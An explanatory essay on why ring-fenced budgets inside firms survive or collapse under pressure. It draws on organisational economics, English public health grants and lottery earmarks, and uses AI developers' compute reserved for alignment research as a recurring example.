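# Ring-fenced budgets inside firms: why they survive or collapse under competitive pressure

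## What a ring-fenced budget is and the ways it can fail

A ring-fenced budget is money, staff, working time or computing power that a firm has reserved for one purpose and said it will not move to another. Firms set up such budgets for work that matters to them but brings in no sales this quarter, such as pharmacovigilance (collecting and analysing reports of harm from medicines already on sale), research that may take ten years to yield a product, and IT security. Another example, at companies that build AI models, is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. A ring-fenced budget is easy to maintain while the firm has plenty of everything, but harder in a crunch, when other parts of the firm urgently want the reserved resource because cash is short, a target is near or a rival is ahead. Some of these budgets survive a crunch intact,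 some disappear, and others stay in the accounts after the work has stopped.

Product development managers have a formal version of ring-fencing, which Cooper (2013) describes in *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?* as "strategic buckets". The leadership team sorts projects into categories, from cost reductions to breakthroughs, and sets each category's share of the research and development (R&D) budget. It then ranks projects only within their category and funds them until that category's money runs out, so a risky long project never has to compete with a safe short one. In firms without buckets, the small jobs come first and, as one executive told a workshop, "there's simply nothing left over" for the big ones. Cooper says management may temporarily cut a bucket that holds too few good projects. That is sensible, but it also weakens the protection, since the managers who judge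 the projects may be the ones who want the money elsewhere.

Moving resources away from long-range work is not always a lapse. Chao and Kavadias (2008) modelled strategic buckets in *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* and found that instability, the chance that what makes a product good will change, shifts the balance towards incremental projects.

### What a firm can reserve

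Most simply, a firm can reserve a sum of money for the year. It can also reserve posts (such as twelve drug safety jobs exempt from any hiring freeze) or working time (such as one day a week for research the employee chooses). An AI developer can reserve compute, the computing power it uses to train, study and run its models, usually measured in chips or chip-hours.

Unspent money can be saved for later, but most other ring-fenced resources can't. Under the UK health department's rules, *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027*, English councils are to carry any unspent part of their public health grant forward in a reserve. Unused computing time, or staff time such as a Friday afternoon, can't be carried forward in the same way. A research team that loses its chips for three months doesn't get that computing back unless the firm gives it extra later.

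The word "ring-fenced" also covers promises of very different strength, which British charities distinguish by name. Trustees have a legal duty to use restricted funds in a particular way. Designated funds are money that the trustees have chosen to set aside, and the label has no legal authority, as the charity-services organisation Stewardship explains. Even people who handle the accounts every year can confuse the two. The law firm Bates Wells (2020) reviewed a health charity that had for many years recorded as restricted some funds that its trustees were free to redirect. A budget that a firm ring-fences by its own decision is like a designated fund, unless a law, a contract or a regulator backs it.

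### Why compute is easier to take than a team

A resource is fungible if its owner can easily move it from one use to another. Specialist teams are not very fungible. A physician who assesses reports of liver damage can't take over a sales region, and a firm that dismisses her to save her salary may need months to find and train a replacement.

The same chips can train a new model, run experiments on an old one or answer customers' queries. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, schedules training around peak hours to save money. The balance between uses can therefore shift within a day. Anthropic said in a 2026 announcement that it trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and matches each job to the chips that suit it best.

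Anthropic had to pay for some of this flexibility. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing describes in-house software that took years of investment to build and assigns work to different chips across several cloud providers. The software is meant to keep costs down and avoid dependence on one supplier, but such software also makes it easy to take chips away from a team.

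Alignment research depends on compute, which a firm can divert to capability research (research meant to make AI models more powerful). Many alignment specialists could also move to capability research with much the same skills, whereas a drug-safety physician has no similar job to move to.

### Three sorts of crunch

In a cash shortage the firm can't cover all its bills, and any unspent money will do, whatever its label.

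A firm approaching an earnings target may be solvent, but its managers want to report a certain profit at the end of the quarter. They therefore look for discretionary spending, which they can cut that quarter without breaking a law or contract or stopping current sales. Delaying a research contract from March to April may be enough. Cooper blames the scarcity of ambitious projects partly on a preoccupation with short-term financial results and on the way firms reward senior people. This is an experienced observer's diagnosis and doesn't measure what managers cut as a reporting date nears.

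Competition can squeeze even a firm with ample money when one input is scarce. Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a clear case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, and still expected the company to need more. Lenders were also willing, and the research group Epoch AI took the financing of one large chip lease as a sign that investors would accept more direct exposure to Anthropic.

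However, it takes time to turn money into chips. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, it had $5 billion in short-term compute expenses, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Forlini notes that Anthropic's main cloud suppliers need compute for their own AI products and could put their own needs first.

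A reservation therefore protects a team only if it covers the resource that has become scarce. When chips are scarce, a guaranteed budget in dollars does little to protect a safety team that has no guaranteed chips, because its colleagues have little use for its money and the money buys little of what the team needs.

### Six ways to fail

Imagine a software firm that has reserved £10 million a year and 40 posts for security. The reservation could fail in any of these ways:

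- An open cut: in October the firm announces that security will get £7 million this year.
- Non-delivery: the £10 million stays in the budget, but the purchasing department keeps placing the security team's orders behind the sales team's until the year is over.
- A stretched definition: the firm spends the full £10 million, having decided that £3 million of work on a prettier log-in page counts as security.
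- Crowding out, a cut in other spending on the same or a related purpose that offsets the reserved money: the firm pays the £10 million and cancels £4 million that its product teams used to spend on fixing their own security flaws.
- Loss of staff while the budget line stays: fifteen of the 40 engineers leave during a hiring freeze, and the firm keeps their posts on the books and empty.
- Absorption into another department: the firm folds the team into product engineering, whose head puts the engineers to work on the next release.

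Only the open cut is obvious to everyone. In the other five cases, the firm can still say, with some truth, that it has set aside £10 million for security.

Several of these failures occurred together in English local government. In April 2013 councils took over responsibility for public health from the National Health Service, along with the ring-fenced grant, which was £2.8 billion for 2014–15. The government protected and increased the grant while councils' general funding fell steeply. For *Raiding the public health budget*, Iacobucci (2014) sent freedom of information requests to all 152 upper-tier councils and received information from 143.

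Sheffield had cut the value of almost all its grant-funded contracts by 11%. It spent the roughly £3 million this released on breastfeeding support, domestic abuse work and other services that it had previously funded from its own revenue. The definition of public health had therefore widened to include more services, and the grant had replaced some of the council's own spending. The city also expected to delete vacant public health posts and make a few voluntary redundancies. Across England, 31 of 132 director of public health posts were vacant.

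Jeremy Wight, then Sheffield's director of public health, defended the choice. He argued that cuts to general funding had forced councils to use the grant "creatively", and that the city had tried to compare the health benefit of the different uses. Two years later, in *Huge potential from putting public health into local government is being lost*, Wight (2016) wrote that the weak point was that the ring fence covered only the grant and not councils' wider public health budgets.

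A narrowly defined purpose is harder to stretch to cover other spending. By 2026/27, according to the Local Government Association, the grant included separate ring fences of £152.8 million for stop-smoking services and £1.1 billion for drug and alcohol treatment, and councils had to track and report that spending separately. Formal conditions do not guarantee compliance, however. *How to deliver on the shift from sickness to prevention*, from the British doctors' union, the BMA, cites a BBC London report that Barking and Dagenham Council had misused nearly £2 million of the grant.

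Crowding out is the hardest failure to catch, because a firm can do it while obeying every rule. If a firm spends £5 million a year on some purpose and then ring-fences £3 million for it, the firm can spend the reserved £3 million and cut its ordinary spending on that purpose to £2 million. Total spending stays at £5 million.

Economists have measured how earmarking affects spending in American states that reserve lottery profits for education. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, found that an earmarked dollar raised education spending by roughly 36 cents more than a dollar without an earmark. Conventional reasoning implies no difference, because states spend far more on education than the earmarked profits. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school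 districts, compared with about 30 cents in states that paid the profits into the general fund. Earmarking therefore increased education spending, but 30 to 50 cents of each earmarked dollar still went to other uses.

Leakage isn't inevitable. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that state funding for higher education rose by about 5% from the second year after a lottery earmark began, and that some increase remained after subtracting the lottery money. All this evidence comes from legislatures, which budget in public. Far fewer people read a firm's internal accounts, so there might be more leakage in firms, but the lottery studies can't show whether there is.

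### A fixed amount or a share

A reservation of a fixed amount can also shrink as a share of the total without anyone cutting it. Suppose a firm reserves 200 of its 1,000 chips for alignment research, and its stock of chips doubles every six months. The reserved share halves every six months, falling from 20% to 1.25% after two years. If the firm had instead reserved 20% of its chips, the number reserved would have doubled along with the stock.

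| Months | Total chips | Fixed 200 chips, as part of the total | Chips under a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 10% | 400 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 5% | 800 |
| 18 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 1,600 |
| 24 | 16,000 | 1.25% | 3,200 |

After two years the firm has kept its promise of 200 chips, but the two promises now differ by a factor of sixteen. The growth rate in the example is plausible. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter of 2026 and 77% in the third, nearly tripling in half a year. Some of that increase came from the high price of short-term capacity, so the number of chips probably grew more slowly than the cost.

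How much the dilution matters depends on the work. Researchers who study small models can do as much with 200 chips as they did before. Those who need to experiment on the newest and largest models will fall behind if those models grow with the firm's stock of chips.

A share shrinks when the firm shrinks, so a fixed amount gives better protection in a cash shortage. A promise of a share must also specify the total it is taken from. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it spent on serving customers. A 20% share of the whole bill would have been worth about $1.8 billion. A 20% share of the R&D part would have been worth less, but a firm could describe either one as "20% of our compute". The term safety share uses the narrower base and means the part of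 a firm's AI R&D compute that counts as safety work. It also matters when the total is measured. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to alignment research was closer to a fixed amount than to a share, because it covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

### Judging whether a reservation held

A ring-fenced budget works if its purpose receives the promised resource when others most want it. A yearly average is not enough to judge this, because a team promised 20% of the firm's chips might get 26% in nine quiet months and 2% in the three months before a product launch, and still average 20% for the year.

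A budget that passes the test may still pay for useless work. Several councils told Iacobucci that they had closed services that did too little for people's health, and a stricter ring fence might have kept those services going. Duncan Selbie, then chief executive of the national agency Public Health England, welcomed the reviews because, he said, a council's duty was to improve the public's health, whatever happened to the existing services. Judging whether a reservation deserved to hold, rather than just whether it did, usually requires evidence about results that budget figures don't contain.

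The known cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists and historians write about scandals and famous firms. An ordinary manufacturer gets no coverage for keeping its safety team intact through a bad year, or for quietly dismissing it. Iacobucci's survey is unusual because it approached every upper-tier council in England. For firms, counting known failures and survivals is a poor way to estimate how often reservations fail, but the cases are much better evidence of how they fail.

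## Why a promise made inside a firm is hard to enforce

Suppose a chief executive promises the research department 1,000 chips for two years, and after eight months takes 600 of them for a product launch. If a cloud supplier had signed a contract for those chips and failed to deliver, the company could sue it. The research department can't sue because it is part of the company, and a company can't sue itself.

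In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) base their theory of delegation on the assumption that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A boss who lets a research director decide something can take back that right whenever she likes. In their phrase, decision rights inside a firm are "loaned, not owned". Workers on Toyota's assembly lines, for example, may pull a cord that alerts a supervisor and can stop the line. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) note that supervisors can end that arrangement by penalising workers who pull the cord or by removing the cord.

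A budget that a firm ring-fences by its own decision is a loan of this kind.

### Why a boss lends authority at all

In Baker and colleagues' model, a subordinate searches for projects. Searching takes effort, but the harder he searches, the more likely he is to find a project he likes. The boss profits from some of the projects he likes and loses money on the rest. If she vetoes every project that would lose her money, some of his searching is wasted, so he searches less. If she approves only 60% of his finds, for instance, his expected reward for each find is 40% lower than if she approved them all.

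She may therefore do better by promising to approve whatever he brings. He searches harder, and he may accept a lower salary in return for the freedom. But if he later brings a project that will cost her $5 million, she can save the money by vetoing it, and no court will stop her.

If the boss can't judge projects when they arrive, the subordinate is the one who is tempted. She has to trust him to propose only projects that are good for both of them, but he gains by proposing one that is good only for him. Researchers with reserved chips face a similar temptation, since they could use the chips for work that helps their careers but does little for the stated purpose.

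Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why borrowed authority can nevertheless last for years. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a subject, and whose aims are close enough to her subordinate's, will usually approve what he suggests, because she might choose something worse herself. An overloaded boss has less time to investigate and approves more often. However, in their model a boss investigates more when she has more at stake. An executive who has never asked what the research department does with its chips may start asking when chips run short, so years of undisturbed control are weak evidence of what will happen in a shortage.

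Aghion and Tirole, unlike Baker and colleagues, accept that a subordinate can own a decision, because a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give someone an irrevocable right to decide a particular matter. They give the example of company directors, whom shareholders elect but over whom they have formal authority only on specific issues, such as mergers. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody in a firm owns any decision, but it offers little protection to a research director whose budget rests on a memo. Law and charters mostly bind the people at the top, who can cancel their own memos. Even if a manager has a written contract and the firm breaks it, he will usually get money rather than the control he was promised.

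### Best in January, not in October

An executive can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analysed this problem, now known as time inconsistency, in government policy. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. People would live elsewhere if they believed the announcement. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the defences.

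Suppose that in January a firm promises its researchers a set of chips for the whole year. If they believe the promise, they start a long project that will be worth $30 million to the firm if finished in December. By October, the unfinished project is worth $18 million as it stands, and the firm could earn $15 million by using the chips elsewhere. The firm takes the chips back because doing so gives it $33 million instead of $30 million.

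Researchers who expect this will choose a short project in January that needs no chips after September. If that project is worth $10 million, the firm ends the year with $25 million, including the $15 million from the chips. It would have had $30 million if it had been unable to take the chips away.

The October decision is correct, given everything that has happened by October. Kydland and Prescott stress that their planners consider the entire future, and that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". But whoever decides in October takes the January choices as given, even though people made those choices based on what they expected to happen in October. Replacing the executive with a wiser one therefore doesn't solve the problem.

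The problem can also arise when everyone has the same interests. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households. In the firm, the researchers have their own interest in finishing what they start, which makes the problem worse.

### The condition for a self-enforcing promise

The firm in the example lasts for one year, but a firm that will need its researchers' trust again next year has a reason to leave the chips alone. No court will enforce a self-enforcing promise, and the promiser keeps it only while keeping it is worth more than breaking it. Economists call an arrangement built on such promises a relational contract. The value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise (Halac 2012).

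Gibbons and Henderson derive the condition from four quantities:

- C is what the firm gets each month while it keeps the promise and the staff trust it.
- D is what it gets in the month when it breaks the promise.
- P is what it gets in every later month, once the staff have stopped trusting it.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth to the firm if it arrives a month later.

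D is larger than C, since otherwise no one would be tempted to break the promise, and C is larger than P, since otherwise there would be no reason to keep it.

A dollar that arrives next month is worth 1/(1 + r) today, and a dollar the month after is worth 1/(1 + r)². Adding up the whole endless series gives 1/r. At 2% a month, a dollar every month for ever is worth $50 today. Keeping the promise is therefore worth C now plus C/r for all later months, and breaking it is worth D now plus P/r. The firm keeps its promise if

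C + C/r > D + P/r

which rearranges to

D − C < (C − P)/r

A promise holds only if the temptation to renege, which is what the promiser would gain at once by breaking it, is no greater than the monthly value of keeping it divided by the monthly interest rate, r. In Baker and colleagues' model, the temptation is the loss the boss would avoid by rejecting a bad project after promising to approve it. The monthly value is the extra amount the boss and the subordinate together gain when the subordinate searches harder for projects.

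In another invented example, an AI developer reserves compute for long-range research. Keeping the reservation is worth $4 million a month to the firm, net of what the chips would normally earn elsewhere, because good researchers join, stay and start ambitious projects. The firm could gain $50 million by seizing the chips in an ordinary month, or $300 million in the month before a big launch.

| Monthly discount rate | Value of keeping the promise | $50 million temptation | $300 million temptation |
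|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | Promise holds | Promise fails |
| 10% | $40 million | Promise fails | Promise fails |

A firm's discount rate, r, can jump from 2% to 10% a month because it covers more than interest. Gibbons and Henderson also include the chance that the relationship will end, since a firm gets no benefit from trust after that. An interest rate of 1% a month and a 1% monthly chance of ending give an r of about 2%. If the interest rate stays the same and the chance of ending rises to 8%, r is about 10%. An 8% monthly chance means that the end is about a year away on average. So if managers come to believe that the race to build powerful AI will be decided in about a year, and that their researchers' trust will be worth nothing afterwards, the promise loses four-fifths of its value and fails even in an ordinary month with no launch approaching.

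Gibbons and Henderson cite a laboratory study by Dal Bó that supports this part of the theory. People played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat, and Dal Bó varied the chance of another round. Players cooperated more when another round was more likely. The study isolates the effect of an approaching end, though its players were not executives and the stakes were small.

### The worst month decides

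In the formula, the firm compares the value of the promise with the temptation it faces this month. Baker and colleagues conclude that whether the boss will keep a promise depends on the extreme payoffs, even though average payoffs determine whether it is worth making. If the firm in the example faces a $50 million temptation in eleven months of the year and a $300 million temptation in the twelfth, the average is about $71 million, far below the promise's value of $200 million. The firm still breaks its promise in the twelfth month, because that month's temptation exceeds $200 million.

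The prospect of a bad month can also undermine the promise. Suppose each month has a one-in-twelve chance of bringing the $300 million temptation, and researchers who see it coming stop relying on the firm at once. Everyone then expects the arrangement to end within a year or so. With r at 2%, keeping the promise is worth only about $35 million in a quiet month, so the firm would break it for the ordinary $50 million.

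Oil companies have faced this problem with governments. Gibbons and Henderson describe a study by Guriev and colleagues, which found that 42 of 161 countries nationalised foreign-owned oil assets between 1960 and 2006, 98 times in all. Governments were more likely to do so when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. A government's respect for foreign ownership when oil prices are ordinary is therefore little evidence of what it will do if they rise very high.

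A more flexible promise may survive where a rigid one fails. Gibbons and Henderson show that two parties can sometimes cooperate fully when the temptation to cheat is low and partly when it is high. They cite Rotemberg and Saloner's finding that firms' profit margins shrink in booms, as they would if colluding firms set lower prices when undercutting one another was most profitable. The AI developer could likewise promise to leave all the reserved chips alone in normal months and half of them in a launch month. If that halves both the temptation and the benefit in launch months, the temptation is $150 million and the promise is worth about $192 million, so the firm keeps its promise. However, the executives who want the chips may also decide what counts as a launch month.

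### Who notices, and what they can do about it

The formula assumes that staff always notice a breach. If the firm thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that they will, it expects to lose $40 million by breaking a promise worth $200 million, so the ordinary $50 million gain makes breaking it worthwhile. A firm that wants the chips therefore has good reason to delay the research department's computing jobs, or reclassify some product work as research, rather than make an open cut.

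Executives also know better than their staff how tempted they are to break a promise. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac studied a boss who alone knows her alternatives to the relationship. A boss with the bargaining power wants to understate those alternatives, so that her promises seem stronger and people work harder, and then break her promises. Researchers who don't know what their chips would earn elsewhere can't tell whether a promise will be kept.

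Staff who notice a breach can deter it only if they can make the firm worse off. Researchers who can leave and are hard to replace lower P, the firm's monthly payoff after a breach. If departures would cost the firm another $3 million a month, keeping the promise is worth $7 million a month, or $350 million in total at a 2% monthly discount rate. That exceeds the $300 million temptation to break the promise, so the reservation survives. If the firm can fill the posts within weeks, the threat to leave barely lowers P. Gibbons and Henderson report a similar pattern in Vietnam, where suppliers gave customers more time to pay if there were few similar suppliers nearby, because customers with few alternatives had more to lose by not paying.

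The threat grows if other staff also respond to a broken promise. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, compares a promise to the whole workforce with separate promises to individuals or groups. Suppose the firm would gain $300 million and lose $200 million by breaking its research promise, and would gain $100 million and lose $400 million by breaking a promise of fair bonuses for the sales staff. If the promises are separate, the firm breaks the one to the researchers. If it would lose everyone's trust by breaking either, it could gain at most $400 million, by breaking both, but would lose $600 million, so it keeps both.

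Sales staff will help enforce a promise made to researchers only if they can see what happens to the researchers and treat it as a warning about themselves. Firms can discourage this by marking a group as separate. Levin describes how Microsoft gave its long-serving temporary workers orange badges instead of blue ones and left them out of the company picnic. The head of an agency that supplied some of them said that when such an assignment ends, "there's not a sense of broken trust". A research department that colleagues see as separate from themselves is likely to get little help from them.

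### Ways to bind the firm

A firm can put the resource out of its own reach by giving it to a separate legal owner. Baker and colleagues treat selling a unit as a way to delegate authority permanently, because courts will enforce the new owner's rights. In our example, the developer could give the chips to an independent research foundation.

The drawback of a separate foundation is that the firm can no longer stop bad projects, including those that lose the firm far more than the foundation gains. The two must also deal with each other by contract. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, argues that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets, and that keeping the work inside one firm becomes better as the two sides come to depend on each other. Chips are fairly generic, but a firm's unreleased AI models are not, so a foundation that owned its chips would still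 depend on the firm's goodwill if it needed to study those models.

The firm and the foundation can also agree to end separate ownership. If the chips are worth $300 million to the firm during a crunch and $200 million to the foundation, both gain if the firm buys them for $250 million. To prevent this, the foundation's charter has to forbid the sale. The firm might also keep the right to appoint the foundation's directors, or decline to pay for the next set of chips.

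A less drastic remedy leaves the resource in the firm but makes it harder to take. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a boss hands over a decision but can take it back at a high cost, or in which several people must all agree before anyone intervenes. The firm could require an outsider's consent before it moves the chips. If overcoming the outsider's resistance would cost $150 million in delay and conflict, the firm would break a promise worth $200 million only if it stood to gain more than $350 million by moving the chips.

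An outsider with a veto may block sensible changes, and usually knows less than the executives. This ignorance also gives the executives their easiest way around the veto. An outsider who has to rely on their account of how the chips are used has, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority without real authority, and will tend to approve what they propose. The firm may also be able to replace a stubborn outsider with a friendlier one.

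Delay can partly substitute for a veto. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Similarly, if a firm must give a year's notice before changing the compute it reserves for research, it can't divert those chips to this year's launch. But it also can't reassign them for a year if the research stops being useful. Kydland and Prescott would allow changes in emergencies. That is reasonable for a government, but an executive under pressure will easily believe there is an emergency.

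Executives can still break a promise they have made public, but they have more to lose if they do. Kydland and Prescott favour rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. A firm could publish the number of chips it has reserved for researchers and report each month how many they received. But rivals would learn something about its plans, and outsiders might mistake a justified change for a betrayal.

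Levin describes how IBM and Hewlett-Packard, known for decades for job security, faced widespread discontent when market conditions forced them to lay people off in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Afterwards both relied more on temporary workers, to whom they had promised less. A firm that finds publicity painful can similarly stop reporting the figure, change what it counts, or make a vaguer promise next time.

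### Where the model may mislead

The formula assumes that staff never trust the firm again after a breach. But both sides lose by refusing to work together, so both have a reason to start again. If the researchers' trust returns after six months, seizing their chips costs the firm about $22 million instead of $200 million, and the firm would gain from breaking its promise even in an ordinary month. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) treats how actively the parties renegotiate as an assumption that modellers have to make. In a real firm, it probably depends on whether the researchers have better offers elsewhere.

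The firm and its researchers can also renegotiate openly before any breach. Suppose the firm could gain $300 million by using reserved chips elsewhere, and the reservation is worth $200 million to it. It can offer the researchers more chips later and still come out ahead. Moving resources to where they earn most is part of a head office's job. But the $200 million leaves out the benefits to people outside the firm, such as patients who would avoid a harmful drug or a public that would be safer if AI were better understood, and these people have no say in the renegotiation. A firm can therefore have good commercial reasons to break a promise even when keeping it would have been better overall.

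Managers may also care about more than profit. Gibbons and Henderson include in the payoff anything that affects how people experience their jobs, such as the feeling of making a difference. An executive who would hate breaking her word as much as losing the firm $150 million can resist a $300 million temptation, because her reluctance adds to the $200 million. But caring about the budget's purpose may not stop an executive from breaking the promise. If she thinks that alignment research is vital and that her rivals neglect it, she may decide that winning the race will do more for it than leaving the chips where they are. She may also leave, and her successor may not feel the same way.

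Finally, staff won't punish a broken promise if it was too vague for them to recognise the breach. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish credibility, whether people believe a promise, from clarity, whether they understand it. Merck asked its drug researchers to behave almost like academics while also producing knowledge that would lead to new medicines. If a scientist there published a lot in an important new field and her budget didn't grow, she could not easily tell whether her manager had gone back on the understanding or had responded fairly to a lack of promising drugs.

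Some vague promises do last. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, pays its workers a bonus that depends partly on dependability and cooperation and is not set by a formula. Over several decades, the average bonus was about as large as the worker's piece-rate pay, and the firm paid out roughly half of its pre-tax, pre-bonus earnings in bonuses. Workers can compare each year's bonus with those of earlier years. Gibbons recalls Williamson's description of relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them", which fits Lincoln well because the two sides have worked out what the promise means through experience.

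A new compute reservation has no such history when the firm first comes under pressure. Specifying an exact number of chips would make a breach easier to recognise, but the firm could deliver all of them and still take away the engineers who keep them running.

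## How pressure reaches the budget

The temptation to break a ring-fence usually starts outside the firm. When the price of its product falls, banks stop lending or cheap imports take its customers, head office has less money than its departments had planned to spend and must decide whose budgets to cut. Economists call this division of money within a firm an internal capital market, although head office allocates the money by order, not through trade.

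### The case for moving money

Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) gives an influential argument for letting head office move money freely between projects. Unlike a bank, head office controls the projects it finances, so it can take funds from one and give them to another. Stein calls this choice among competing projects "winner-picking". In his model, it creates value even if the firm can't raise more money from outside.

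A ring-fenced budget costs a firm the most in a crunch, which is also when it changes what gets funded. Suppose a firm has reserved $10 million for a research project that will be worth $12 million to it. In an ordinary year, the best project it turns away would be worth $11 million for the same outlay, so head office would have funded the research anyway and the reservation costs nothing. After a shock, the firm has to turn away better projects, and the best of them is worth $18 million. The reservation now costs the firm $6 million.

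Even a self-interested chief executive has reason to put money where it earns most. Scharfstein and Stein explain in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) that an executive who enjoys running a large company may invest too much in total, but for any given total she would still rather run a more valuable company. They allow for exceptions, such as a pet project.

Winner-picking also depends on head office's ability to judge projects. In Stein's model, an internal capital market may work better when head office oversees a small and focused set of projects. Executives who know refineries well may be poor judges of a toxicology laboratory, and are likely to find the refinery manager's forecasts easier to believe.

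### Who wins the argument

Scharfstein and Stein try to explain why firms seem to misallocate investment. In their model, a division manager can spend his time running the division or strengthening his bargaining position. He might accept unnecessary speaking invitations to attract job offers, or keep accounts so opaque that no successor could understand them. When the chief executive divides the next round of investment, she has to offer him at least as much as he could get elsewhere.

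A chief executive can make up the difference to a division manager with a higher salary or with more capital for his division, since managers enjoy running something bigger. Shareholders would prefer her to pay cash. But she is their employee, and under the contract that suits them best, she personally loses less by wasting some of the investment budget than by paying him more.

Suppose the manager has an outside offer worth $500,000 more to him than his present job, and he values the perks and satisfaction of running a division at 5% of its output. To keep him with capital alone, the chief executive would have to expand his division until it produced another $10 million of output, using money that might have earned far more elsewhere.

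Managers of weak divisions do more rent-seeking, because their divisions lose less output when the managers neglect their regular work. Strong divisions end up subsidising weak ones, a pattern Scharfstein and Stein call "socialism". They expect it to be worst when divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives.

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) reaches a similar result by a different argument. In its model, divisions can cooperate or pursue their own interests. NBER Digest's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998) illustrates this with Gucci's handbag and perfume divisions, which both benefit if neither damages the brand. To win the weaker division's cooperation, head office may give it money that would have earned more in the stronger one. Money goes to the better opportunities when divisions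 have similar resources and opportunities, but it can go to the least efficient division as they become more different.

Data on diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993 fit these predictions. On average, the stock market valued diversified firms 9.6% below comparable single-business firms, and those with more varied investment opportunities were worth less. However, the firms chose which businesses to own, so something else about them may explain both the variety and the low value.

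If internal politics decides where money goes, taking it from a reserved budget may not help the firm. The $10 million taken from research could go to the manager who bargained hardest instead of to the $18 million project. Politics can also protect a department that earns little if its head is respected and is someone whose departure would hurt the firm. But that protection depends on the head's position, which can change within days, as it did for Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who helped lead its alignment team.

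### From the price of oil to a chemicals plant

A firm that cuts research in a bad year may be short of money, or it may have decided that the research has become less promising. To tell which, economists look for a shock that reduces the firm's cash without changing the prospects of the department whose budget is cut.

*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) examines how the 1986 collapse in oil prices affected 26 large companies that owned oil businesses and, between them, 39 units in other industries. The companies significantly reduced non-oil investment compared with the median firm in each industry. Cheap oil should not have had this effect if each unit's budget depended only on its own prospects. The decline was concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

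*Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) reports that investment by the non-oil units fell by an average of 1.46% of their sales, but disputes Lamont's explanation. Schnure reasoned that a firm that had plenty of cash in 1985 and ran short in 1986 should have cut investment by less than its cash flow fell, because it had money to spare at the start. Only 12 of the 26 firms fitted that description. Six had more cash flow than the year before. DuPont's cash flow rose by more than $750 million, yet it cut capital spending by $309 million.

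Other signs of shortage were also missing. The group's holdings of cash and liquid securities rose by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion. More than half the firms bought back shares, and the average firm raised its annual dividend payments by $30 million. Schnure concluded that the firms had cut investment because they had fewer projects worth funding.

His figures make it unlikely that most of these companies ran out of money, but they don't show why the non-oil units cut back more than their competitors. Perhaps executives who had tolerated weak units while oil was profitable became stricter once it wasn't. In that case, a ring-fenced budget could be cut even at a company with plenty of cash.

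It is also unclear whether the cuts removed waste. Lamont thought oil money had been propping up underperforming businesses, which would make the cuts an example of winner-picking. He pointed out that five of the 39 units (13%) had invested more than their pre-tax income in 1985. Schnure found that 69% of firms in the same industries had done the same, which makes the non-oil units look frugal.

### A cent short of the target

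A shock can also reach a budget through a profit forecast. Firms generally count spending on research, training and routine maintenance as a cost straight away, so cutting it quickly raises reported profit. If a firm with 100 million shares is one cent per share short of its earnings target, it needs another $1 million in profit after tax. At a 25% tax rate, it can close the gap by cutting about $1.3 million of this spending before the quarter ends.

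In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 senior financial executives what they would do if they were about to miss an earnings target, and interviewed another 20. Duke's Fuqua School of Business reported in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* that 55% would delay starting a project, even if this sacrificed value. Executives also mentioned deferring maintenance and hiring. In the published paper, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance.

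Graham's explanation is that investors expect firms to cut spending to hit earnings targets. One finance chief told the researchers that "everyone manages earnings to hit the target". If so, a firm that misses by a cent looks as if it tried everything and still fell short. An executive who spares the research budget and misses the target can't easily convince investors that nothing worse is wrong.

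Rajgopal suggested that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, had made executives more likely to postpone maintenance and profitable projects. He said they had become wary of even legal accounting adjustments and apparently preferred these delays. This is plausible, but a single survey in 2003 can't show how executives behaved before the law.

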